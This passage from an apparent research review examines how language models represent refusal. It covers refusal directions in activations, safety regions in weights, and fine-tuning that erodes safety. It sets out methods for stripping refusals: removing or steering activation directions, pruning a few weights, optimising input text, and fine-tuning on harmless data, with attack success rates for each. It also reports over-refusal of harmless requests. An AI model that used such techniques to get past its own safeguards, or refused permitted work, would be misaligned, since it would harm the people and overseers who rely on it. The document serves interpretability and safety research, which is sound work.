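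This makes it unlikely that helpfulness training destroyed these models' ability to recognise harm deep into an answer. They could recognise it and refuse, but in ordinary writing they seldom did so after the opening. A model can also recognise harm without refusing. In a small DeepSeek reasoning model, the inserted header was much less effective at producing refusals, yet a probe on the same tokens still detected nearly all the harmful answers.

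## The refusal direction and what it reads

The inserted-header experiments suggest that a model can recognise harm without refusing. To study how recognition leads to refusal, researchers often look for a refusal direction in the model's activations. If one direction controls refusal, safety training may have added little more than a simple mechanism for turning refusal on and off. Joint training would be responsible only if learning helpfulness and refusal together made that mechanism simple.

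### A difference of two averages

The usual method runs a model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, then averages its activations over each set. The refusal direction is the difference between the averages:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

Suppose the activations have only two numbers, the harmful average is (4, 5) and the harmless average is (1, 1). Then *r* is (3, 4). Adding *r* to a harmless request's activations moves them towards the harmful average. If the model then refuses the request, the direction is sufficient to cause refusal.

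Removing the direction tests whether refusal depends on it. For an activation *x*, the operation is

$$x' = x - (\hat r\cdot x)\,\hat r$$

where *r̂* is *r* scaled to a length of 1, here (0.6, 0.8). The harmful and harmless averages both become (0.16, −0.12), so the average difference between the two sets is gone. If the model now answers harmful requests, its refusals depended on something that lay along *r*.

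Neither test shows what that something is, because every average difference between the two sets goes into *r*, including differences of topic. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examined how a 1.7-billion-parameter model declines questions it can't answer. The difference of averages reflected the topics of the questions and how current the facts were, while a direction from a trained linear probe corresponded mainly to words that open a refusal. The study didn't test whether refusals of harmful requests use the same direction.

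### Thirteen chat models

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues applied this method to 13 open chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. They computed many candidate directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, then chose the one that best controlled refusal while changing little else. Removing that direction lowered refusal rates on 100 harmful requests and led to unsafe answers. When they added it instead, the models refused harmless requests, and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

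The Qwen and Yi models in the study learned safety through fine-tuning, and the Gemma and Llama models through preference optimisation. A single direction controlled refusal in both groups, so the result isn't specific to either method. But all 13 models were trained for both helpfulness and safety. Without a model trained only to refuse, the study can't show whether joint training contributed to the result.

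The direction also didn't control refusal completely. The table gives attack success rates in per cent on 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that comes before the conversation.

| Model | Unmodified | Direction removed | Direction removed, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
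| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

With its default system prompt, the largest Llama 2 model still resisted more than 95% of the harmful requests after its refusal direction was removed. The Llama 2 prompt contains explicit safety guidelines and the Qwen prompt is minimal, but Arditi and colleagues found that this difference did not fully explain the result. They suggest that the Llama models may respond differently to system-level instructions in general. In those models, refusal seems to have depended partly on something the direction did not capture.

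### More than one direction

A difference of averages gives only one direction per layer and position, so it can't show whether other directions would work too. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradients to search for directions that control refusal, with a penalty for changing the model's answers to harmless requests.

The directions they found had fewer side effects. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, removing the difference of averages lowered Gemma 2 9B's score from 61.1 to 52.8, while removing the optimised direction lowered it to 56.7. Across seven models, the score fell about 40% less with the optimised directions. Some of the apparent entanglement between refusal and general ability may therefore come from an imprecise estimate of the direction. This could apply to the plain-SFT Llama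 whose general knowledge collapsed when Nguyen and colleagues steered it, since they also used a difference of averages.

Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions of directions that control refusal. They started with several perpendicular directions *b*<sub>1</sub>, …, *b*<sub>*n*</sub> and considered every combination

$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_n b_n, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

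excluding zero. Such a region is called a cone. They tested 256 directions from each cone and found cones of up to five dimensions that control refusal in all the models they tested. Larger models seemed to support more dimensions, although the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as dimensions were added. Even so, five is a small number in an activation space that has 5,120 dimensions in the largest model they studied.

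Perpendicular directions can still belong to one mechanism. When the researchers removed one direction, the other often became weaker in later layers, because those layers combine their inputs nonlinearly. They therefore set a stricter test, in which removing either direction must not change the other's strength at any layer. Several directions passed, though each new one controlled refusal less well than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more suppressed refusal more than removing the original difference-of-averages direction.

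This is good evidence that refusal has several partly separate controls. It is weaker evidence about how models normally refuse, because an optimiser can find directions that ordinary text seldom activates. The researchers addressed this by optimising input text to suppress one of the independent directions, and the model then complied with 36% of harmful requests. This shows that input text can affect that direction, but the text they used was not ordinary. The researchers also optimised all the directions towards the same target answers, so they may have missed mechanisms that produce other kinds of refusal.

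### Different reasons for refusing

A model may decline a request because it is dangerous, incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed directions for 11 categories of refusal and related behaviour, including hate speech, professional advice, ambiguous questions and over-refusal. The cosine between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Safety refusals were more similar to one another than to refusals due to missing information or limited ability.

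The method can by itself produce a cosine of 0.5 between two refusal directions, so that value doesn't establish that they overlap substantially. Ten of the 11 directions start from the average of the same pool of benign prompts. If that average and the averages for two kinds of refusal are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, and the two directions meet at 60 degrees, which is a cosine of exactly 0.5. Two kinds of refusal could therefore have this cosine even if they differed from each other as much as each differs from ordinary compliance.

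Son and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing refusals with matched controls. They found that, at every layer, knowledge-based and safety-based refusals were less similar to each other than their control prompts were. Shared prompt templates can't explain this result, which supports the view that the two kinds of refusal differ internally.

Adding the different directions nevertheless had much the same effect. In a test with 200 prompts, Joad and colleagues found that stronger steering along any of the 11 directions increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing information.

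Steering along the refusal direction adds the same vector whatever the prompt contains, so it doesn't help the model distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. We should expect it to raise refusal rates for both, even in a model that normally distinguishes them well. The effect of steering therefore does not necessarily reflect how the model separates the two without it.

Refusals looked more varied inside the model. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. One group of features appeared across many kinds of refusal, and others appeared only in particular styles or subjects. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the model still refused about 30–50% of requests that were incomplete, indeterminate, unsupported or humanising (treating the model as a person).

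The refusal direction can also vary by language. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that the Belarusian direction closely matched the English one, while the Bashkir direction was nearly perpendicular to it. Part of that gap depends on the layer used for the comparison, because the Bashkir signal peaked in later layers.

### Over-refusal is not quite the same signal

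Over-refusal is the most plausible effect of interference between helpfulness and refusal. If training a model to refuse harmful requests simply makes harmless requests that resemble them trigger the same mechanism, both kinds of refusal should use the same direction.

*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B, using legitimate tasks that involved alarming text, such as judging the sentiment of "How to kill a person?" At layer 17, the direction for refusing these tasks had a cosine of 0.41 with the direction for refusing harmful requests. Both directions start from the average for benign prompts the model answered, so the triangle argument applies again and the overlap may be smaller than the cosine implies.

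The over-refusal direction changed with the task. In the model's activations, a wrongly refused translation request lay near other translation requests and away from harmful ones. Over-refusals also varied along more dimensions than refusals of harmful requests, which makes them harder to correct with one vector.

Removing the harmful-refusal direction lowered refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%. It also reduced over-refusal, but by less. A task-specific correction eliminated over-refusal and preserved more refusals of harmful requests. In this model, over-refusal seems to depend partly on the ordinary refusal signal and partly on the task.

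Joad and colleagues found that removing a safety direction brought over-refusal close to zero in their test, but this result may not extend to all over-refusals. Their harmless prompts came from several general benchmarks, whereas Maskey and colleagues placed alarming text inside a separate task. A model that mistakes a harmless question for a harmful one may be making a different error from a model that correctly recognises harmful text but misunderstands what the user wants done with it.

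### Recognising harm and refusing it

A difference in a model's activations between harmful and harmless requests could represent the harm itself or the decision to refuse, and researchers often assumed that one direction represented both. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that each has its own direction. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Zhao, Huang and colleagues measured harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and refusal at the template tokens that follow.

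Steering along the harmfulness direction could make a model interpret a harmless instruction as harmful. Steering along the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without changing the model's judgement of harmfulness. Zhao and colleagues also found cases in which a model refused a request it had internally judged harmless. The error in such an over-refusal would lie in the decision to refuse, since the model had assessed the request correctly.

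Fine-tuning experiments give further evidence that a model can lose much of its refusal behaviour and still represent the harm in a request. When Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept harmful instructions, the models' internal representation of harm barely changed. A detector based on that representation matched or outperformed Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate safety classifier, across several kinds of attack.

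The causal evidence from steering is less consistent. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that adding a harmfulness direction reversed 33% of judgements in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B it initially reversed 23%, but this effect disappeared in a stricter test that matched the size of the intervention and compared it with random directions.

*HARC* (2026) starts from the same separation and fine-tunes models to link the two directions in both the prompt and the answer. It reports better safety without losing general ability. If a link has to be added, ordinary safety training presumably connects recognition and refusal less strongly than it could.

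### How much of the model's knowledge refusal uses

Reblitz-Richardson measured what information a refusal depends on. The main experiment gave Olmo 3 7B Instruct 42 pairs of requests that were closely matched but called for opposite judgements. For example, one request might ask for help embezzling an employer's funds, and the other for help managing them honestly. Copying activations from one request in a pair to the other shifted the model's refusal signal and its moral-judgement signal.

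The experiment then copied only directions associated with moral content. The table gives the share of the full shift that this reproduced.

| Moral directions copied | Moral judgement | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Moral judgement used more of the model's information about morality as more directions became available, while refusal's use of it levelled off after three. Copying a single direction for harmfulness shifted refusal by 0.33 of the full amount. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in this model depends on a narrow cue for harm and does not use most of the model's information about morality.

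There are three reasons for caution. With 42 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for a summary of the gap between judgement and refusal runs from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. The harm cue accounts for only a third of the effect on refusal, so most of what refusal depends on remains unidentified. Olmo 3 is an awkward test case because, in a separate test, it refused only about 17% of the requests with the most harmful intent.

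Other models gave different results. In Llama-3.1-8B, moral directions reproduced 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgement, while the harm cue alone reproduced 0.59 of the effect on refusal, so refusal in this model seems to draw on moral content broadly. In Qwen2.5-7B, refusal drew on more than the harm cue, but 19 pairs were too few to show whether it drew on as much moral content as judgement did.

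For gpt-oss-20b, which reasons before answering, the evidence is only correlational. During its reasoning, the refusal direction had a cosine of 0.49 with harmfulness and 0.13 with the remaining moral content. Inserting arguments into that reasoning also made the model refuse 7 of 7 harmless requests and comply with 6 of 10 requests it had refused. The wording of the request therefore doesn't fix whether this model refuses, and a bad argument in its reasoning can change the decision.

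### When the direction appears

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, followed a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model through its released training stages to find out what produces this geometry. Removing the estimated direction had almost no effect on the base model, which already refused little. After SFT, the model refused nearly all of the test's harmful requests, and removing the direction reduced those refusals. The direction stayed closely aligned through DPO and RL, but removing it had a larger effect after those stages.

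The base-model test can't rule out an earlier refusal mechanism, because a model that seldom refuses has few refusals to lose. Reblitz-Richardson compared the directions in Olmo 3. By the end of pretraining, the moral-content directions had a cosine similarity of 0.999 with their final pretrained form, and SFT then rotated them by about 40 degrees. The base model's closest equivalent to the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.155 with the chat model's refusal direction. That is about twice the upper end of the range expected by chance, so pretraining produced a weak precursor and later training produced most of the rest.

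These results indicate that the change happened after pretraining, but they can't show whether it happened because safety training came late or because it was combined with helpfulness training. SFT introduced most of the safety examples and mixed them with ordinary instructions, so both possible causes were present at the same time.

### The effect of repeated openings

Labunets proposes a more specific cause, which is that refusals tend to start with the same word. The argument uses the gradient of the SFT loss at the first token of an answer. For example *i*, the gradient with respect to the model's last-layer activation is

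$$g_i = \sum_k p_i(k)\,w_k - w_{r_i}$$

Here *p*<sub>*i*</sub>(*k*) is the probability the model gives to token *k*, *w*<sub>*k*</sub> is the vector the model uses to score that token, and *r*<sub>*i*</sub> is the correct first token. If every refusal begins with "I", the last term is the same in every example, so training pushes the activations for many different harmful requests in a similar direction.

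Stable rank measures how evenly a set of vectors spreads over different directions. It is 1 if they all lie along one line and higher if no single direction dominates. For the first tokens in the training data, the stable rank works out as

$$\frac{1}{\text{share of refusals with the most common first token}}$$

The stable rank of the first-token targets is 1 if all refusals start with the same token, 2 if the most common token starts half of them, and 8 if eight tokens are equally common. How the activations change also depends on the model's predictions and on how each layer transforms the gradient. Across 60 harmful prompts, the measured stable rank of the activation changes was only about 1 to 3.

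In the most direct test, Labunets fine-tuned versions of the chat model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. The questions were the same for every version, but the refusals used 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens. Among versions that refused at similar rates, about 60%, those trained on more varied openings had a more spread-out refusal signal, and removing one direction eliminated fewer of their refusals.

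Changing the wording of the refusals changed the geometry even though these fine-tuning sets contained no helpful answers, so competition with helpfulness data in the same stage can't explain the difference. But the model had already learned to be helpful and to refuse, so the experiment doesn't show what geometry would emerge if a base model learned only to refuse.

The robustness result also covers only the removal of a single direction. If refusal spreads over several directions, removing one will leave more of it behind, but removing several might still disable it. Wollschläger and colleagues found this pattern in Gemma 2 2B. Labunets's theory covers only SFT and the first token of each answer. The study supports the idea that wording is one cause of a concentrated refusal signal in a small model, but it doesn't show that varied wording would make refusal robust in general.

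If repeated openings do create much of the refusal direction, a stock first word would make refusal "shallow" in two senses, by concentrating it in one direction and by limiting it to the first few tokens. One could still occur without the other, because a model trained on 16 different openings might use more directions and still have learned only how to begin a refusal.

### Three training methods compared

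Nguyen and colleagues' comparison of plain SFT, SFT with reasoning and ORPO also tests whether mixed data determine the geometry. The two SFT versions used the same mixture of general and safety prompts, while ORPO used 11,179 prompts from a related safety dataset.

Each method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's direction and from those of the other two methods. In all three models, the directions from plain SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the one from SFT with reasoning, even though ORPO used different prompts from plain SFT and SFT with reasoning used the same prompts as plain SFT. In Gemma, the plain-SFT and ORPO directions still had a cosine similarity of 0.72 in the late layers.

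The components that most affected refusal also changed with the training method. Nguyen and colleagues compared attention heads with feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process each token separately. After plain SFT, the most influential component in Llama was an attention head that worked against refusal. After SFT with reasoning, it was a feed-forward block that promoted refusal. After ORPO, the influence was spread more widely across components.

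The base model also mattered. In Qwen, feed-forward blocks had the most influence after all three methods, while in Gemma, plain SFT and ORPO both spread influence fairly evenly across the components tested. The internal mechanisms and geometry of refusal can therefore depend on the training method and the base model, even when the mixture of helpfulness and safety data is the same.

The study is less informative about what does. If the closest pair of directions were random, the same pair would be closest in all three models one time in nine. The paper also doesn't compare training runs with different random seeds, so some of the differences between methods could be variation between runs.

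The reasoning versions also begin their answers differently. The Gemma and Qwen versions wrote out their reasoning before answering both harmful and harmless requests, so the first token no longer separated refusal from compliance. That alone could change the measured direction if the direction partly represents the opening words of a refusal, as Labunets suggests. The comparison therefore mixes a change in what the model learned about safety with a change in how its answers begin.

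### Control and understanding

A model usually either refuses or answers, and a single direction is enough to represent that choice. Suppose one model refuses any request containing the word "kill", while another works out what the user wants and what harm might follow. If the final decision in both models depends on a single direction, removing it will disable refusal in both. Removing the direction can therefore show that refusal depends on it, but doesn't measure the reasoning that led to the decision.

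Maskey and colleagues eliminated most of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals of harmful requests by removing one direction from the model. Reblitz-Richardson found that the same model's refusals draw on moral content about as broadly as its moral judgements do. The two studies used different prompts, but together they suggest that refusal can be easy to remove even when it doesn't depend on a narrow cue.

A rich internal representation doesn't prove deep understanding either. A linear probe might detect harm from alarming words, and even closely matched requests differ somewhat in wording. A better test would vary the meaning and wording of requests independently, then check which one the refusal signal follows.

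Removing refusal also had different side effects in the two models that Reblitz-Richardson studied most closely. In Olmo 3, accuracy on moral judgements barely changed, from 75% to 73%. In Llama it fell from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions left it at about 75%. By the usual definition, refusal is more entangled with the rest of the model in Llama. But this may be because refusal in Llama uses more of what the model has learned. If so, removing the entanglement would be a doubtful goal for safety training.

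## Whether refusal has its own place in the weights

Activations show how a model handles one request, but training changes the weights. If joint training links refusal to helpfulness, both behaviours should depend on the same weights. Alternatively, refusal may depend on a "safety region", a small set of weights or directions that affects little else. Developers could then protect that region while training the rest of the model.

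*Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for a safety region. Changing the region should change how the model responds to harmful requests, and it should not affect the model's other abilities. Different collections of harmful requests should also lead to the same region, since otherwise its location may depend on the data used to find it.

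### Concentrated but shared

*Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) was an early search for a refusal region in the weights of the Llama 2 chat models. Wei, Huang and colleagues estimated how much each weight mattered for refusing harmful requests and, separately, for following ordinary instructions. Removing the weights that mattered most for refusal made the 7-billion-parameter model stop refusing, but its average accuracy on six general tests fell from 58% to about 35%.

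The researchers then excluded weights that ranked highly for ordinary instructions. Removing the weights still on their list, less than 3% of the model's total, raised the attack success rate close to 100% while accuracy stayed above 50%. When they did a similar search over directions in the weight matrices, removing about 2.5% of the directions was enough.

These results are easier to understand if we separate whether refusal is concentrated in a few parts of the model from whether those parts also support other abilities. Suppose a model has ten parts. Switching off part A lowers refusal by 60 points and mathematics by 50. Switching off part B lowers refusal by 30 points and mathematics by 1, and the other eight parts barely affect refusal. Refusal is concentrated in A and B, but of the two, only B is separable from mathematics. A search for the parts most important to refusal therefore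 finds A first, but finds B if it excludes parts important to mathematics.

Refusal can also depend on a set of weights without being located there. To refuse a request for help with fraud, a model has to understand the request, recognise the harm and write a suitable reply. Breaking any one of these steps could stop the refusal. The weights that Wei and colleagues isolated may therefore be a small, specialised part of a process that otherwise uses general abilities.

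Freezing the weights most important to refusal did little to preserve it during fine-tuning. When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 100 ordinary instruction examples, the attack success rate reached 94%. Freezing the 67% of weights judged most important to safety lowered the rate only to 89%.

### Projecting an update

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for a safety region in the changes that alignment makes to a model. For Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B and three sizes of Qwen2.5, they subtracted the base model's weights from the chat model's to get the alignment update. They then ranked the directions in this update by how much of the change lay along each.

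A two-dimensional example shows how they used these directions. Suppose alignment moved a model's two weights by (4, 3), and let *u* be the direction of that move. Any later update can be split into a part along *u* and a part at right angles to it, the same way researchers split activations to remove the refusal direction. Suppose harmful fine-tuning moves the weights by (−2, −1), which is nearly opposite to *u* and so undoes part of the alignment, and mathematics training moves them by (−1, 2).

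| Update | Part along *u* | Part at right angles | Share of squared length along *u* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (−1.76, −1.32) | (−0.24, 0.32) | 97% |
| Mathematics | (0.32, 0.24) | (−1.32, 1.76) | 3% |

Removing the part along *u* would delete nearly all of the harmful update and leave the mathematics almost intact. If alignment had a separate safety region, real updates should look something like this.

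Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned each chat model on 20,000 mathematics problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful examples. The main alignment directions accounted for about the same share of both weight updates, and random directions accounted for a similar share.

The directions did differ in their effect on behaviour. The table shows the effect of keeping only the part of an update that lay along a quarter of the alignment directions. Each cell gives four results, which are those before fine-tuning, with a random quarter, with the main quarter and with the whole update. The harm score runs from 1 to 5, where 5 is the worst.

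| Model | Mathematics accuracy after mathematics training (%) | Harm score after harmful training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13 / 16 / 21 / 36 | 2.80 / 3.11 / 3.29 / 4.07 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47 / 50 / 53 / 61 | 1.55 / 1.66 / 1.80 / 2.09 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 61 / 63 / 64 / 72 | 1.47 / 1.55 / 1.71 / 2.16 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74 / 75 / 74 / 81 | 1.30 / 1.44 / 1.56 / 2.12 |
| Llama 2 7B | 20 / 23 / 24 / 30 | 1.74 / 1.91 / 2.34 / 3.41 |

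Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the main directions amplify useful and harmful learning alike. In their view, any change along these directions has a large effect on behaviour.

The two smallest models fit this description well. In the other three, the main directions helped harmful learning more clearly than they helped mathematics. In Llama 2 7B, they raised the harm score by 0.60, compared with 0.17 for random directions, while the two mathematics results were only a point apart. This could be a sign of some specialisation, but the pattern wasn't consistent. After training on a mixture of mathematics and harmful examples, Llama 2 had the same harm score, 1.91, with the main quarter as with the random one, although a gap remained in the largest Qwen model.

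The researchers also tried the reverse operation on models trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples. Removing the main alignment directions from the update made harmfulness and mathematics accuracy fall together. Compared with removing random directions, it lowered accuracy more and reduced harm at about the same rate. A developer who used this method to filter out harmful learning would do no better than if they discarded part of the update at random.

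These operations barely changed general knowledge or refusals of harmless prompts in two Qwen models, so neither a general collapse nor over-refusal explains the results. Projecting one layer at a time in the smallest Qwen model didn't separate safety from learning either.

A safety region might still lie outside the main alignment directions. To check, the researchers measured how much the main directions of different updates overlapped. Alignment and harmful training affect safety in opposite ways, so a shared safety region should make their updates overlap strongly. But in the chat models, the useful and harmful updates overlapped most. Both of those updates came from short fine-tuning runs on the same chat model with the same settings, which could account for some of the overlap and makes the comparison less decisive.

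None of this contradicts the finding that one direction in the activations can control refusal. Ponkshe and colleagues point out that such a direction can have a strong effect in one model without being a stable region used only for safety.

### Training for safety alone

If joint training causes this entanglement, a model trained only for safety should have a more distinct safety region. Ponkshe and colleagues made two such models by fine-tuning the base versions of Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 2 7B on answers labelled safe in the BeaverTails dataset. They found no separate safety region in these models either. The weight changes from safety training overlapped more with those from mathematics training than with those from harmful training.

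This suggests that joint training isn't required for entanglement, but the test has two weaknesses. BeaverTails rates helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and its safe answers include helpful ones as well as refusals, so the "safety-only" models also learned to be helpful. The training was also weak, lowering the harm score of Llama 2 7B only from 4.27 to 3.54, compared with 1.74 for the ordinary chat version. These models therefore had little safety behaviour to locate. A version of Llama 3.2 1B trained with DPO showed the same pattern, but its data also covered both harmful and harmless interactions.

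Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, separated the two goals more cleanly. They started with Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models that could already follow instructions, and used DPO to train one copy of each on harmlessness preferences and another on helpfulness preferences. They then looked for the neurons whose activations had changed most.

The researchers reproduced over 90% of the safety gain by copying the activations of about 20,000 neurons, between 3% and 6% of the total, into the instruction-tuned model. Safety was therefore fairly concentrated. But the safety and helpfulness models shared about 15,000 important neurons. Copying these neurons' activations from the helpfulness model into the safety model made it more helpful and less safe in all three model families. Copying in the other direction had the opposite effect.

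The shared neurons that Tanwar and Atanasova found in reward models might have been active on almost any conversation. Chen and colleagues have better evidence against that explanation, because the neurons that changed during preference training for reasoning matched the safety neurons much less closely. Each copy of their model learned from only one kind of preference, so joint preference training wasn't necessary for the overlap. The copies' common starting point may still have contributed, because it had been trained on general chat conversations that could have included refusals.

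A third study, *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), fine-tuned finished chat models on only refusal data, which consisted of 4,000 prompts designed to defeat refusal, each paired with a safe response. It compared changing all the weights with using LoRA, which restricts the change to a few directions in each weight matrix.

In Llama-3.1-8B, training all the weights and training with LoRA both cut the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 18.3% to below 1%. Full training lowered general-knowledge accuracy from 54.5% to 9.3%, while LoRA lowered it only to 53.5%. In manual checks, the fully trained models often refused harmless requests. The LoRA updates were also nearly perpendicular to the main directions of the original weights, with similarities typically below 0.1, compared with more than 0.4 for full training.

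Both versions learned from the same refusals and no helpful examples, so joint training can't explain the difference. The amount of interference depended heavily on which weight changes the method allowed.

The low similarity doesn't establish that safety naturally occupies a separate region. LoRA builds its updates from directions that start at random, and a similarity near zero is hard to interpret in so large a space, as it is with gradients. The training data did have some effect, because LoRA updates for finance and code overlapped more with the original weights than the safety updates did. LoRA also isn't a dependable way to get the same safety with fewer computing resources. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) reports that it consistently gives weaker safety than full fine-tuning. In Mou and colleagues' own DPO experiments on Llama,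 attacks succeeded 11.2% of the time with LoRA and 6.5% with full training.

### Whether different datasets lead to the same weights

Li and colleagues checked four published methods for finding safety regions, including Wei and colleagues'. The methods work at different scales, from individual weights to whole layers. The researchers ran them with ten safety datasets and measured agreement as

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{parts that appear in all ten regions}}{\text{parts that appear in at least one region}}$$

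An attempt to reproduce the results of the method that looks for whole layers failed. For the other three methods, overlap was mostly between 0.28 and 0.72, though one result was 0.01.

The overlap of 0.28 is a strict measure because it counts only the weights common to all ten regions, as a share of the weights that appear in any of them. Suppose each dataset yields a region of 100 weights, of which 80 are common to all ten and 20 are unique to that dataset. The overlap is then 80/(80 + 200), or about 0.29, even though any two regions share 80% of their weights. Random regions of this kind would have almost no overlap. The ten regions therefore overlapped far more than chance would predict, although they weren't one fixed region.

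When Li and colleagues removed the parts that also mattered for ordinary instructions, the overlap between the ten regions fell from 0.62 to 0.16 for whole neurons in the Llama 2 chat model. Removing the same parts from every region lowers the overlap only if those parts make up a larger share of what the regions have in common than of everything they contain. So the parts common to the regions were disproportionately those that refusal shares with general ability, while the parts that looked specific to safety depended much more on the dataset.

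The content of the data explained some of this variation. When each dataset covered a single kind of harm, the two methods that score individual weights found more similar regions for more similar requests, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.77. For whole neurons, the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.28. Two regions can also do the same job with different weights, which a measure of overlap can't detect.

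### The weights behind harmful answers

A model might lack a separate region for refusal and still have one for writing harmful answers. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) searched for weights that support harmful answers but matter little for ordinary tasks. Removing at most about one weight in 100,000 greatly reduced harmful output, even after the researchers had disabled refusal, and left most general abilities largely intact. Removing randomly chosen weights of similar size had almost no effect.

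Refusal and the ability to write harmful answers could each be disabled without disabling the other. Removing the weights for factual recall with the same method also reduced the ability to write harmful answers, so the method doesn't make every ability look separable.

The separation was incomplete. After the intervention, Llama-3.1-8B refused 70.1% of harmless questions about finance, up from 2.3%. The Qwen models usually still answered, but often apologised first.

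These findings can be reconciled with those of Ponkshe and colleagues. The main directions of an alignment update contain whatever alignment changed most, whereas Orgad and colleagues excluded weights that mattered for ordinary tasks. A tiny separable component, like part B in the ten-part example, could therefore exist without showing up in those main directions. Model size may also matter, since Orgad and colleagues found no useful separation in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and the clearest separation at 14 and 32 billion, while Ponkshe and colleagues tested no models above 7 billion.

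Orgad and colleagues also followed Olmo 3 7B through its training stages. They disabled refusal and measured how much they could reduce harmful answers while losing no more than ten points of factual accuracy. The reduction was 38.5% after SFT, 94.1% after DPO and 95.6% after RL. If the DPO data mixed safety with general prompts, as it did for Olmo 3 Think, harmful answers became easier to separate from general ability during joint training. The comparison can't show whether the mixture, the DPO objective or more training was responsible.

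## Why later fine-tuning removes refusals

Developers often fine-tune a finished chat model on their own data to adapt it to a narrower job. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that this can weaken refusals even when the data contain nothing harmful. They fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on public datasets of everyday instructions and helpful answers, such as Alpaca and Dolly. Both models became less safe, though training on harmful examples weakened safety more.

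Two explanations have been suggested for why later fine-tuning removes refusals. The model might forget its safety training because the new data contain no safety examples, or the new data might train it to favour helpfulness over harmlessness. Only the second explanation involves a conflict between the two goals, and neither requires the developer to have taught them together.

### Conflict with the new task

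If training on a harmless task pushes a model away from refusal, the task gradient should conflict with the gradient from safety data. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the cosine between the two gradients as the share of harmful examples in the task data increased.

| Harmful share of the data | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the safety gradient | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.16 |

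With only harmless data, the task and refusal gradients were almost perpendicular, so a small training step on the task should barely change refusal. The gradients conflicted once the researchers added harmful examples. However, the harmless task in their default setup was judging the sentiment of film reviews, which needs only a very short answer. Training on general instructions might conflict more with refusal. A single cosine for the whole model can also hide conflicts that cancel out, as Cai and colleagues found between attention heads.

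SafeGrad removes the conflicting part of the task gradient, much like Yu and colleagues' projection, and adds a KL penalty that keeps the model's answers to harmful requests close to the original model's. When a quarter of the data was harmful, the model answered 4.2% of harmful requests unsafely after SafeGrad, 53.8% after ordinary fine-tuning, and 37.5% after fine-tuning with 100 safety examples mixed in. When only 5% of the data was harmful, mixing in safety examples worked as well as SafeGrad (3.1% and 3.3%, respectively). Removing conflict therefore seems to help most when a larger share of the data is harmful, and conflict at the start of training is a poor explanation for the damage from harmless data.

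### A hundred harmless examples

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, tested how little harmless data it takes to undo refusals. They started with the released chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They also trained two safer versions of each, one on 256 safety examples and one on 10,000 harmful requests with explicit refusals. They then fine-tuned every version on examples from Alpaca. The table gives attack success rates on HEx-PHI in per cent.

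| Model | Before | 100 examples | 5,000 examples | 100, with LoRA | 5,000, with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 0.0 | 85.7 | 74.8 | 24.5 | 58.8 |
| Llama, 10,000 refusals | 0.0 | 59.6 | 67.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 |
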